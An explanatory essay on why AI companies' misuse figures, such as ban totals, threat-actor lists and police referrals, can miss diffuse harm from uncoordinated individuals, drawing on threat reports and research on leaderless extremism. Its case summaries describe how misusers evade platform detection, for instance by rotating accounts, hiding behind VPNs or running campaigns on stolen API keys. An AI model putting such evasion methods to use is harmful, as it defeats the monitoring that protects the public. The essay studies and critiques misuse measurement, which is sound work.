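# Why misuse metrics that count accounts and actors can miss diffuse AI-enabled harm

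## What misuse reports count, and what leaderless harm is

In AI misuse reports, the companies that run AI models describe how people have used those models to do harm and how the companies responded. Some reports are pages of totals that a company updates every few months. Others are threat reports, in which a company's investigators describe individual cases in detail. The units differ between reports. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported more than 40 "networks" since February 2024 in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

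Counts of accounts and groups may not reflect how much harm people do with AI. Research on political violence shows that some of it comes from people who share a cause and a set of methods but take orders from nobody, and that a list of known groups is a poor guide to what they will do. If people misuse AI in the same scattered way, a company could count every account and every group correctly and still miss much of the damage.

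### Accounts, actors and operations

An account is a registration with a service. One person may hold several accounts, an office may share one, and a business may use one to connect the model to software that interacts with thousands of people.

A threat actor is a person or group that a company has identified as the source of deliberate misuse. The US standards agency NIST gives a looser, general definition in its glossary entry *threat actor*: "an individual or a group posing a threat". The threat actors in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) include suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals.

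An operation is coordinated activity by linked accounts that investigators treat as one case. Investigators must judge where one operation stops and the next begins. Anthropic found several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. The affiliates had their own tools and ways of working. Anthropic's investigators judged them to be parts of one operation, but others might have counted four or five.

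Numbers built from these units are enforcement counts, which record what a company did about misuse, such as banning accounts, disrupting operations or referring cases to police. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the steps its own investigators follow. First, detection tools, staff, outside partners or public sources turn up something suspicious. Investigators then review what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, work out who is behind it. Then the company bans the accounts. Misuse that nobody notices at the first step is not counted.

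An invented case shows how far the units can drift apart. A man runs a romance scam on his own. He uses one account to write opening messages and a second to translate the replies, and he keeps a third in reserve. Twenty people send him money before the company acts. What the company then reports depends on how far its investigators get:

| What the investigators manage | People | Accounts banned | Operations | Threat actors | Victims |
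|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They link all three accounts to him | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| They ban all three but never link them | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| They find only one account | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The last column never moves, and it is the only one that describes harm.

A count of banned accounts can also record a large operation as a single account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned account belonging to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to edit status reports on a campaign against dissidents. The reports indicated that the campaign involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts.

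A count of operations also gives each one the same weight, even though the damage varies from one to the next. OpenAI estimated that a single romance scam, which it called "Date Bait", was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Four months later, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) reported two Chinese propaganda campaigns whose posts mostly drew little or no visible response.

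### Rates instead of totals

Epidemiologists face this problem too, because hospital admissions records leave out people who stayed ill at home. They work with rates, which can also be applied to AI. Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or outputs that are harmful at a given time, including those nobody has acted on. Incidence is the number of new harmful events in a period, usually per unit of population or use. The denominator is the total a count is divided by to give a rate, such as all users, all conversations or all the people at risk.

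The same events can look alarming or trivial depending on the denominator. If pupils in a school district of 10,000 pupils make sexual deepfakes (fabricated images of a real person) of 30 classmates in one year, the incidence is 3 per 1,000 pupils. If the image generator produced ten million pictures that year, the same 30 cases amount to 3 per million pictures. *Measures of disease frequency and disease burden*, a HealthKnowledge text for public health students, recommends counting only people who could suffer the outcome in the denominator, which for school deepfakes means pupils, because including people who are not at risk lowers the rate. Prevalence is a different measure, such as the share of pupils who have a deepfake of them in circulation today, regardless of when it was made.

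Social media companies have measured prevalence for years. Meta's *Prevalence* defines it for Facebook and Instagram as estimated views of rule-breaking content divided by estimated total views. Reviewers label a sample of views, and a result of 0.18% to 0.20% would mean that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views showed rule-breaking content. Because the sample comes from what people saw, it includes posts that moderators missed. An AI company could in principle sample conversations in the same way.

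When a violation is very rare, Meta's sample contains too few examples for a precise estimate, so Meta can give only an upper limit, such as "no more than 4 views in 10,000". The measure also leaves out private messages and makes the large assumption that harm is proportional to views. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), an earlier statement of the idea, multiplied the number of views by the impact of each view, and noted that impact was much harder to gauge.

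### Leaderless resistance, networked extremism and lone actors

Joosse (2007), in *Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion*, defines leaderless resistance as a strategy that encourages individuals or small cells to commit political violence without leaders or a support network. People on the radical right, and later radical environmentalists, adopted it partly to avoid detection, infiltration and prosecution by the state.

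Networked extremism is a milieu in which loose online ties, shared material and imitation connect people, in place of membership in an organisation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research organisation, calls much the same thing "post-organisational" extremism. ISD's *The challenge of post-organisational violent extremism and terrorism* (2021) describes the typical attacker as having no connection, or a very loose one, to any particular group and drawing instead on a common culture and ideology.

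A lone actor is a person who carries out an attack alone and without direction, though often with social or online ties to others. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn, 2015) uses a working definition that excludes direct support and outside direction but allows for inspiration. The definition also includes small cells, though the experts who drafted it disagreed about this. The narrower sense, one person, is easier to compare with counts of accounts and actors. Many lone actors have presumably never heard of leaderless resistance as a doctrine, but they need only have picked up the ideas and methods.

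### Diffuse harm

These terms come from the study of political violence, but most AI misuse is not political. The broader notion is diffuse harm, which is large or serious in total but comes from many people who do not coordinate. It takes at least three forms that need different measurements.

One is the rare, severe act by people with no working connection to each other. In the European Union, most terrorist attacks and plots in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells that had formed on their own, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026*. Some attackers have no political aim. *True Crime Community*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, describes an informal online fandom of that name. In November 2025, a bombing at an Indonesian high school injured 97 students. The alleged bomber, a 17-year-old pupil, carried replica rifles that referred to massacres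 in several other countries, and he had posted a video that seemed to imitate an earlier member of the fandom. In December 2026, ISD's *Hybrid Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* linked the same community to a surge of school attacks across 15 countries that autumn. Such attacks can happen without anyone giving an order. Establishing whether AI played a part in them requires evidence from individual cases.

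Other harm is common, moderate and caused by many people. Sexual deepfakes made by classmates are a clear example. Each case is moderate in scale because it targets one pupil, though it may hurt that pupil badly. The person responsible is another teenager with an app, and cases in different towns are unconnected. These cases are common enough that a survey of pupils could estimate their frequency, whereas bombings are too rare to estimate this way.

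Other contributions are so small that they matter only in total. If 50,000 people each sent a public consultation one AI-written letter under a made-up name, no single letter would have an effect, but together they would make the consultation useless. There would be no victim to file a report and hardly any sender worth investigating, so only a sample of the letters would reveal the problem.

All three have a low concentration of harm, meaning that the total comes from many sources instead of a few. In the ShinyHunters cases, harm was highly concentrated. Anthropic found that in one of them, an intruder used a single software supplier to take data from thousands of its customers. When harm is that concentrated, disrupting one operation removes a great deal of it, so counting operations is reasonable.

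Diffuse harm is easy to confuse with other kinds of harm. Coordinated misuse, for example, can look diffuse. In one of the Chinese campaigns, OpenAI found accounts posing as Americans from many walks of life who were worried about electricity bills. A social media team at one private company was most likely running them. A workable test is whether stopping one party would stop the others. Accidents, such as a model giving a nurse the wrong dose, are not diffuse harm either, because nobody has misused anything. Harm to the user, as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal person, is also a different category, and Anthropic handles it under a separate protocol. These categories can overlap, since a man whose delusions grow in conversation with a chatbot, and who then attacks a neighbour, has both been harmed by the system and harmed somebody else.

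### A weak claim and a strong claim

People often confuse two criticisms of enforcement counts. The weaker claim is that the counts do not measure harm. The stronger claim is that they underrepresent isolated misuse, because companies find organised misuse more easily.

The weak claim should not be controversial. Facebook (2021) made the point about its own "proactive rate", the share of removed content that it had caught before any user complained. The rate for hate speech had passed 97%, but the company wrote that this figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Anthropic similarly warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse", and OpenAI notes that its evidence on the impact of scams comes mainly from what the scammers themselves typed. So if bans double from one half-year to the next, the cause may be more misuse, but it may equally be more users, a better detector or a new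 rule.

The strong claim is that detection probability, the chance that those doing the counting find a given harmful user or event, is higher for gangs than for people acting alone. Undercounting alone doesn't establish this. If a company catches one harmful user in ten, whether the user belongs to a gang or acts alone, its count misses nine-tenths of the problem. That is a serious error, but the proportions are still right. If gangs are a third of the cases the company finds, they are about a third of all cases.

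Organised users are probably easier to detect than people acting alone, because they leave matching traces. In OpenAI's report, one small set of accounts wrote in Chinese, kept mainland office hours, used VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and drafted emails in the name of the same consultancy. An investigator who finds one such account has a lead to the others, but someone who acts alone and asks a few questions offers no such lead. In counter-terrorism, *Lone Actor Terrorism*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a similar assumption that people without a chain of command, and so without its messages, may escape the usual means of detection. Policing Insight, a police affairs publication, judges tools built for groups such as al-Qaeda to be far less effective against individuals.

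But the parallel is imperfect. The police may know nothing about a man who plans an attack in a notebook. If he plans it with a chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot has every word on its servers, and an automatic filter can flag a dangerous request without knowing whether the sender is working with anyone. Anthropic has issued millions of bans but writes up few operations, which suggests that most bans do not begin with a search for a group. The strong claim could therefore be true of threat reports but not of ban totals, and of deepfakes but not of bomb-making, where a single question may be enough to be flagged.

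The evidence starts with the companies' own enforcement reports, since the dispute is about their numbers. Case studies of leaderless extremism come next, followed by data comparing counts of groups with counts of attacks, to check whether the two have diverged before. A numerical model is then used to estimate how large a gap unequal detection could create. The remaining sources, which do not depend on a company's decision to act, are case reports of attackers who used chatbots, tests and samples of AI output, and finally victims' reports and incident databases. These sources help determine what better indicators would have to track and how much of the strong claim holds.

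## What company enforcement reports show

Cases of misuse are lost at every step between detection and the ban, and more are lost when a company decides which are worth publishing. Some of these losses include both groups and people acting alone, while others are mostly of people acting alone.

### How a case gets into a report

A company has to detect misuse before it can report it. Anthropic trains its systems to recognise the signals people produce when they use Claude to plan propaganda campaigns, choose targets and write the material. It also receives tips, which exposed two of the nine influence operations (covert attempts to manipulate public opinion) in its September 2026 report. One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the other from OpenAI, which had seen repeat offenders on its own platform. Both tips depended on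 someone already watching the people involved, but nobody is watching a man who asks a chatbot to help him harass his former wife.

Past cases also shape what the company finds next. After removing an operation, Anthropic often builds a detector for its "behavioral signature". One Kenyan operator, for example, repeatedly asked for political tweets in batches of exactly 50, a habit a detector could pick up. Building such detectors is a sensible defence, but it skews the statistics, because investigators keep getting better at finding the kinds of misuse they have already found. Misuse that consists of a single request in ordinary words has no such pattern, so it goes uncounted unless the request is alarming enough to trip a filter.

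Next, a person has to review the account. No team could review 11.4 million accounts by hand in six months, so most bans presumably involve little or no investigation. Those users are counted in the ban total, but the public learns nothing about what they did.

Investigators find the most when the activity they detect is linked to other accounts, sites or organizations. In one case Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites on shared hosting to a single account and a French advertising agency. The sites had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-written social media posts led to a fake think tank with copied academic work on its website. When one person misuses one account, investigators have no such links to follow.

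Attribution, or working out who is behind an account, is easier when an organisation is involved. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they kept naming their institutions in conversation, and their documents carried official footers. A person acting without an organisation leaves fewer such clues. Investigators can sometimes still locate them, as Anthropic did when it placed the sole operator of a fake-news pipeline in a particular district of Bangladesh. Organisations can also be hard to identify. OpenAI could not establish which institution was behind the campaign it named "Tech and Tariffs", although the users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system.

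AI may be making attribution harder. Anthropic's investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a clue that a state or well-funded team was involved, but now say this clue is no longer reliable. Misuse that nobody can attribute may still lead to bans, but it adds little to a list of threat actors.

Ban counts also miss cases. A ban may come after the user has got what he wanted, and it does not stop him from acting. A person whose account OpenAI had banned later carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. Companies can also respond without banning anyone. Anthropic may warn or suspend a user. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that ChatGPT would soon be able to end chats that show a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI might pause an account after several such endings. A count of banned accounts may leave out all of these users. If a company switched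 from bans to pauses, its ban count could fall while it acted against more users.

Finally, the company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic picks "the most notable and novel threat activity", and this step does the most to keep diffuse harm out of the reports, because harm done by thousands of unconnected people is usually repetitive. The first scammer to use a chatbot for love letters was worth writing up, but the ten-thousandth is not, even though his victim has lost just as much money. Better detection would not change that, since the company would still leave out repetitive cases.

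### Who appears in the threat reports

A tally of 17 cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report gives some idea of which actors end up in enforcement reports. It covers the report's six cyber cases, nine influence operations and two of its surveillance cases. Seven cases from OpenAI's February, June and August 2026 reports serve as a comparison. Four of those come from press summaries of the February report. Sophia (2026), writing for Reuters, described a person linked to Chinese law enforcement, a dating scam and a set of accounts that posed as law firms to target fraud victims. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) described the fourth case, a small set of accounts, probably from China, that asked about US persons and the locations of federal buildings.

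| Who was behind the case | Anthropic (17 cases) | OpenAI (7 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| A state body, or people working for or aligned with one | 6 | 2 |
| Criminals working for money | 3 | 2 |
| A company | 3 | 1 |
| An opposition movement | 1 | 0 |
| An individual with no known backer | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear | 2 | 2 |

Several of these classifications are debatable. The one company among OpenAI's cases was a private Chinese firm that worked for provincial government clients, so it could also go in the top row. One of Anthropic's two unclear cases is an espionage effort whose operators included two undergraduates in Hunan, and the other is the Kenyan tweet-writer, who may have been working for an agency. The rows also group cases by who the work was for, which can hide how few people did it. For example, Anthropic traced an operation on behalf of the United Arab Emirates, with some 300 fake influencer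 accounts, to a single user.

A lone individual can evidently appear in a threat report, but the two in the table each did as much as a small organisation. One, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause), targeted 42 organisations, gained access to at least 14 of them and built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement. The other, the Bangladeshi operator, rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 300 fabricated news stories.

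None of this shows how common lone misuse is. Anthropic's report also covers scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs), and individuals may be more common in some of those areas. Even a complete count would reflect which cases the editors chose to include as much as who the users were. Two lone-user cases out of 17 would be consistent with lone users causing a tenth of all the damage or nine-tenths of it.

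Both companies try to grade the effect of propaganda using the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic rated the Kenyan tweets Category One. It gave Category Four to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose scripts were broadcast daily on a local radio station. The scale measures how far content spreads and provides little information about how it affected the people who heard it, but it does distinguish a failed campaign from one that found an audience. It doesn't apply to fraud or stalking cases.

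Google and Microsoft report in much the same way. Google's threat intelligence group organised its January 2025 report on misuse of the Gemini models around government-backed hackers and influence operations. Microsoft's researchers follow attackers across many products besides AI models. In July 2026 they published a report on a method of theft through hotel WiFi that Anthropic had also seen Russian spies use. Both companies start from known attackers and examine what they do. This helps when the attacker is a Russian intelligence unit, but it does little to find people who belong to no group.

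### Eleven million bans

Ban totals avoid some of these problems, since a case doesn't have to be attributed or interesting to be counted. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. Its latest figures show 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026. If bans measured harm, misuse of Claude would have fallen by more than a third in early 2025 and grown almost eightfold in early 2026.

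The total combines bans for breaching the Usage Policy, which forbids harmful uses, with bans for breaching the consumer and commercial terms of service or the policy on supported regions. A student in Iran who used a VPN to get help with homework would count the same as someone who used Claude to write ransomware. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by type of harm, or even by which rule was broken. All four published totals would be consistent with 300,000 bans for harmful use in each half-year, with breaches of the terms and the regions policy making up the rest.

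The definition may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic said it banned accounts for Usage Policy violations and named no other grounds. The longer list of rules appears in the July 2026 version. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of ban, or it may only have described the same count more fully. The published text fits both readings. If the count did expand, the 2025 and 2026 totals should not be treated as one series.

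Besides more users and better detectors, part of the jump may come from automated sign-ups by people who open many accounts because they expect to lose some. The Bangladeshi operator alone would have added 29 to the total. Anthropic does not publish the number of accounts with its ban figures, so readers cannot work out what share of accounts it closed.

Appeals give some evidence of mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. A year earlier, it had received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, or 3%. Bans also rose sharply over that year, so one plausible reading is that Anthropic banned more broadly and caught more people who had done nothing wrong, though it may also have become more lenient on appeal.

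Anthropic reversed 0.4% of its latest bans and received about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Some innocent users will have switched to a competitor instead of appealing, and some guilty ones will have opened another account. The number of overturned bans is therefore closer to a minimum for the number of wrongful bans than to an estimate of it. Appeals also provide no information about harmful users whom a company never banned.

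### The study of 832 cyber accounts

Anthropic staff tried to describe a larger set of banned users systematically in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods, which produced 13,873 observations. Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

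The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used the model to develop malware. Only 54 used it for "lateral movement" (spreading from one machine to others inside a network), but they tended to have high risk scores.

The percentages cover only accounts with enough detail for the researchers to map onto the catalogue, so a user who asked for one phishing email and left was unlikely to be included. The median account in the study used 16 techniques. For every account in the study, Anthropic banned about 1,700 accounts, for all reasons, in the second half of 2025 alone.

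The share of riskier accounts can also rise because of a change in which accounts are documented. Suppose investigators document 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones in the first half of the year, so a third are riskier. In the second half, they again document 100 riskier accounts but have time for only 100 low-risk ones. The riskier share rises to 50%, even though misuse itself has not changed. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase they report. They also point to more requests that make sense only for someone already inside a network, which are better evidence of a real shift than the scores are.

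These data don't establish the study's further claim that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. A hand-picked subset can show what its members did, but not how many others there were. The study also uses "account" and "actor" almost interchangeably, so someone who rotated through 29 accounts could appear as 29 actors.

Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the researchers saw more low- and mid-skilled people using models in live attacks. If one person with modest skills can now do what used to take a team, the size of a group is a worse guide to the damage it can do. However, the same data also give reason not to assume that harm is spread thinly. The only case they describe as reaching the maximum score of 100 was an espionage campaign that broke into government and infrastructure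 targets in several countries, and it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

### Reports about children and referrals to police

Some enforcement figures count reports that a company sent to another organization. US companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the reports to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, concerning 126,226 pieces of content. The page gives no total of banned accounts, so the two companies' main published numbers cannot be compared directly.

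The number of reports can exceed the number of people or incidents involved. OpenAI's account of the first half of 2025 says that the company may send several reports about the same user or image, and that its total includes supplementary reports. Some reports also concern material that AI did not make. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. In these cases, a user uploaded an image that already existed. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for detecting new material, and 193 concerned things like grooming or trafficking.

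The comparison with a year earlier can mislead in a similar way to the ban totals. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic listed 613 pieces of content reported to NCMEC and described only hash matching. The later figure counts reports instead of pieces of content and includes the new classifier's output. These changes explain only part of the increase, since the hash matches alone are some 20 times the earlier total, but readers cannot tell from the published numbers how much of the increase came from more abuse, more users or more thorough scanning.

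Hash matching counts against the strong claim for known images on a company's own service. A file's fingerprint matches whether the uploader belongs to a ring or has never spoken to another offender, so there is no obvious reason why people acting alone should be harder to catch there.

Referrals to police also tend to concern individuals, judging by the few public examples. In a post published on 30 October 2026, which its *Safety* news page lists as "Community safety report and new protections for teens", OpenAI disclosed that it had made "over 200" law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of the year. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not give the countries or agencies involved, the number of arrests, the figure for any earlier quarter, or the number of users and conversations the referrals came from.

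OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer, aged 36, who allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to talk about attacking police and killing his son, who was eight. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian government. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer says that he is innocent and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

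Whether or not the accusation is true, the case shows that a company can identify a man who is talking only to a chatbot. Two examples chosen by the company do not show how often this works. OpenAI may have found most of the people who discussed violent plans with ChatGPT that summer, or only one in fifty.

The number of referrals also depends on OpenAI's threshold for notifying police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out how the company handles signs of violence. According to Rijo's account, OpenAI notifies police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, and trained staff review the automatic flags in context. A user need not have named a target, a method and a time. If reviewers became a little more cautious, referrals could rise from 200 to 400 without any change in what people were planning.

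Queries are even harder to interpret. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on queries sent to AI models about biological weapons. A biology student revising for an exam might send 40 questions about a dangerous pathogen, while someone who meant to use the pathogen might send one.

OpenAI has promised to publish more in a Community Safety Report, which is due every six months from early 2027. The first will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the company has committed to explaining how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems, and to including anonymised examples, policy changes, new safeguards and "relevant data". It has not committed to publishing any particular figures, such as the number of referrals by country, bans or chats that ChatGPT ended automatically.

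Most interestingly, the commitment says the report should address how effective the safeguards are. To do this properly, OpenAI would have to estimate how many dangerous conversations its systems missed, which can't be worked out from a count of referrals. Examples of how violence usually shows up in conversations would also be a change from case studies that companies choose for their novelty. But OpenAI has promised only to share "meaningful findings", and it will decide which findings those are.

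### Misuse with no account to ban

All of these figures come from companies that can see what their users type. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine. The user needs no account, and no company has a record of the conversation. The figures above exclude this kind of misuse, and would still exclude it if Anthropic or OpenAI improved their detection.

Private use hides state propagandists as well as isolated people, and nobody knows the proportions, so this gap is not further evidence that the counts miss isolated people in particular. Organised users have at least as much reason to go private, and more money for the hardware. OpenAI noted that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that its operators run locally. The Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's reports may therefore be only the part of the effort that used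 an American product.

For common harms such as sexual deepfakes, users may reach a model through a small app maker. The app maker can build an image tool on an open model and sell it to teenagers who could never have set up the model themselves. The teenagers then have accounts with a firm that may have no investigators and publish no reports.

A related gap exists even for models that companies keep on their own servers. Software connects to such a model with an API key, a kind of password, which attackers can steal. Anthropic found that the French-speaking hacktivist had run his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing his traffic with that of the rightful owners. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, the data-theft collective, switched to their victims' keys during break-ins. In such cases the account belongs to a victim, so closing it would add one to the ban total but leave the attacker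 free to use another key.

### What the companies want the reports to do

The companies can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that they never meant their threat reports to measure prevalence. Anthropic hopes its findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns and give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. OpenAI also says it wants to raise awareness and share insights with partners. Publishing unusual cases makes sense for these purposes. A security team learns little from another report of a familiar romance scam, but it can act on a list of web addresses that a new group of hackers is using. Anthropic includes such lists with many of its cases.

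There is evidence that the exchange works. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through information from OpenAI, and it shared its own findings on other campaigns with the platforms carrying the content. The study of the 832 accounts led Anthropic to update the detectors in Claude. A prevalence estimate would not have led to any of these results.

This defence applies better to the case studies than to the totals. No partner can act on a figure of 11.4 million bans or 200 referrals, so such numbers are useful only for informing the public about the scale of the problem or of the response. The defence also fails when a company draws general conclusions from the cases it happened to catch. Anthropic, for instance, reports that most of the propaganda it discovered drew little or no real engagement, and adds that it often sees campaigns before they launch. Campaigns it stopped early had no chance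 to find an audience, and the sample excludes those it missed.

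## What case studies of leaderless extremism found

Police and intelligence agencies had a similar problem long before AI companies did. They knew most about organised groups, because these had members to follow and messages to intercept. Some extremists responded by giving up organisation altogether.

### From Beam's essay to Kaplan's history

The best-known argument for leaderless extremism appears in Beam's *Leaderless Resistance* (1992). Louis Beam, a Klansman with strong ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, first wrote the essay in 1983. He took the idea from Ulius Louis Amoss, an American intelligence officer who proposed it in 1962 as a way to resist a communist takeover of the United States. Beam proposed using the same method against the federal government.

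Beam argued that in a movement with a chain of command, one informer can bring down everybody below him and often people above him. Communist parties had reduced this risk by dividing members into cells that knew nothing of each other, but those cells still needed a headquarters and outside money, which Beam's movement lacked. He therefore proposed very small cells, some of only one person, with no headquarters.

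Beam recognized the objection that people who never communicate can hardly cooperate. He answered that members of a movement share an outlook and follow the same news, so they will tend to react in the same way, and that others will "take their cue from others who precede them". He admitted that much could be said against the method and called it "a child of necessity", but he believed that it had worked in the American Revolution and would work again. According to FDD (2010), a Washington think tank, the essay became prominent after an October 1992 meeting in Estes Park, Colorado, where Beam was a featured speaker and whose convenor reprinted his text.

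Jeffrey Kaplan's 1997 history, also called *Leaderless Resistance*, traces the method further back, to the National Socialist Liberation Front, a neo-Nazi group of the early 1970s led by Joseph Tommasi. Kaplan also asked whether Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, was an example of leaderless resistance, but he could not decide. Joosse (2014) explains in *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare* that Kaplan wanted proof of a link between the people who promoted the strategy and the person who acted, and he could not establish that McVeigh knew Beam's essay. McVeigh seems to have drawn mainly on the novels of William Pierce, a white supremacist.

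Later writers dropped Kaplan's requirement. In 2003, Simson Garfinkel applied the term "leaderless resistance" to any groups that use cells and lack two-way command links, and Jeremy Pressman wrote that it need not be a conscious choice. Under their definitions, it doesn't matter what McVeigh had read. A researcher using Garfinkel's definition would count many more attacks from the same events than one using Kaplan's. The broader definition is more useful for AI because few people who misuse a chatbot are likely to be following a doctrine.

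### The Earth Liberation Front

Beam's strategy never caught on widely among the racists he wrote it for, but radical environmentalists had more success with it. The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) began in Britain in 1992. By 1997 it was active in the United States, where people acting in its name burned ski resorts, car dealerships and forestry offices. The FBI linked the ELF to 600 criminal acts between 1996 and 2002, which caused $43 million in damage.

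The ELF had no members in the usual sense. People who set fires sent anonymous messages to two activists, Craig Rosebraugh and Leslie James Pickering, who publicised them and gave interviews. A website reported attacks and published three guidelines: cause economic damage to those who profit from destroying nature, educate the public, and avoid harming people or animals. Rosebraugh told sympathisers that they had no realistic chance of joining an existing cell and should start their own.

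Most research had treated leaderless resistance as a way to avoid the police. In his 2007 study of the ELF, which the thesis reprints, Joosse found that it also helped a movement avoid internal disputes. Earth First!, the movement from which the ELF split, held open meetings at which members argued about philosophy, spirituality and politics. At one, 23 proposals were on the floor at once. The ELF held no meetings where supporters could have these arguments, so animal rights activists could act under the same name as people who thought that releasing captive animals damaged ecosystems. A 37-page arson manual, which the ELF website carried for a time, hardly mentioned the environment.

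Some of the people police caught had come to environmentalism late. Jeffrey Luers, who was sentenced to more than 22 years for arson, said that anarchist beliefs and animal rights had radicalised him first. Joosse later decided that he had overstated the movement's lack of ideas, because enough of its supporters shared the outlook of the anti-globalisation movement, but he still thought the movement he had studied was too varied to define.

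This openness makes the FBI's count of 600 acts hard to interpret. Anyone could paint the ELF's name on a wall, and Joosse remarks that there may have been no safer way to commit insurance fraud or take revenge by arson. The total may therefore include crimes that had nothing to do with the environment. It may also leave out fires that sympathisers set but never claimed.

### What takes the place of orders

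People who receive no orders still need to know what to attack and how, and they need a reason to think it worthwhile. A shared story supplies part of this. A stranger could learn from the ELF's guidelines who was to blame and which kinds of damage were acceptable, and McVeigh may have taken similar guidance from Pierce's novels.

Published methods supply practical knowledge, and they can reach people whom the author would never have recruited. Wiebo Ludwig, a former preacher in Alberta, was convicted in 2000 of bombing a gas well. He had used ideas from a sabotage handbook by Earth First! co-founder Dave Foreman. Ludwig was a strict religious conservative who criticised women for working outside the home, and a green activist who admired his campaign called him a "patriarchal diehard". He probably wouldn't have lasted long in a group with most other radical environmentalists, but he didn't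 need to join one to use the book.

*Scattered Attacks*, a study of the collective side of lone-actor terrorism, notes that such attacks tend to cluster in time and space. Imitation could explain the clustering, but so could a war or an election that angered many people at once.

Finally, attackers get recognition from an audience. For *Notes to the underground*, Brown (2020) interviewed former ELF affiliates and examined how claims of responsibility helped to organise the movement's activity as well as signalling to outsiders. When someone publicly claims responsibility for a fire, sympathisers who have never met him learn what he attacked and how people reacted. The audience need not approve. The ELF's fires made the news even though the *New York Times*, in the 62 articles Joosse analysed, often portrayed the group's spokesmen as "dangerous clowns" and gave little space to their beliefs.

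### Sageman, Hoffman and al-Qaeda

In 2008 two American scholars publicly disagreed about how much terrorist organisations still mattered. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued in *Leaderless Jihad* that the main threat to the West had shifted from al-Qaeda's leaders to what he called "bunches of guys". The Hudson Institute's *How al-Qaeda Works* describes these as small radicalised groups that planned attacks without guidance from a broader organisation.

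Sageman divided al-Qaeda's followers into three waves. The first were men who had gone to Afghanistan to fight the Soviets in the 1980s. The second were men who joined Osama bin Laden in the 1990s and received training. The third came after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and acted in al-Qaeda's name without joining any organization. Sageman drew on a database of more than 500 people and trial transcripts from several countries. He thought the third wave would fade unless heavy-handed governments kept giving it new recruits.

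Bruce Hoffman of Georgetown University replied that al-Qaeda had regrouped in Pakistan and was directing attacks again. He cited a July 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate that called al-Qaeda the most serious threat to the country. He also cited the head of MI5, the British security service, who said in November 2006 that she knew of nearly 30 plots, often linked to al-Qaeda in Pakistan.

Each man also criticised the other's evidence. Hoffman pointed out that Sageman had not published the names in his new database, so nobody could check it. Sageman complained that Hoffman relied on official summaries and testimony when he could have studied court documents. Both complaints seem fair, and both apply to AI misuse reports, which summarise cases that outsiders cannot examine.

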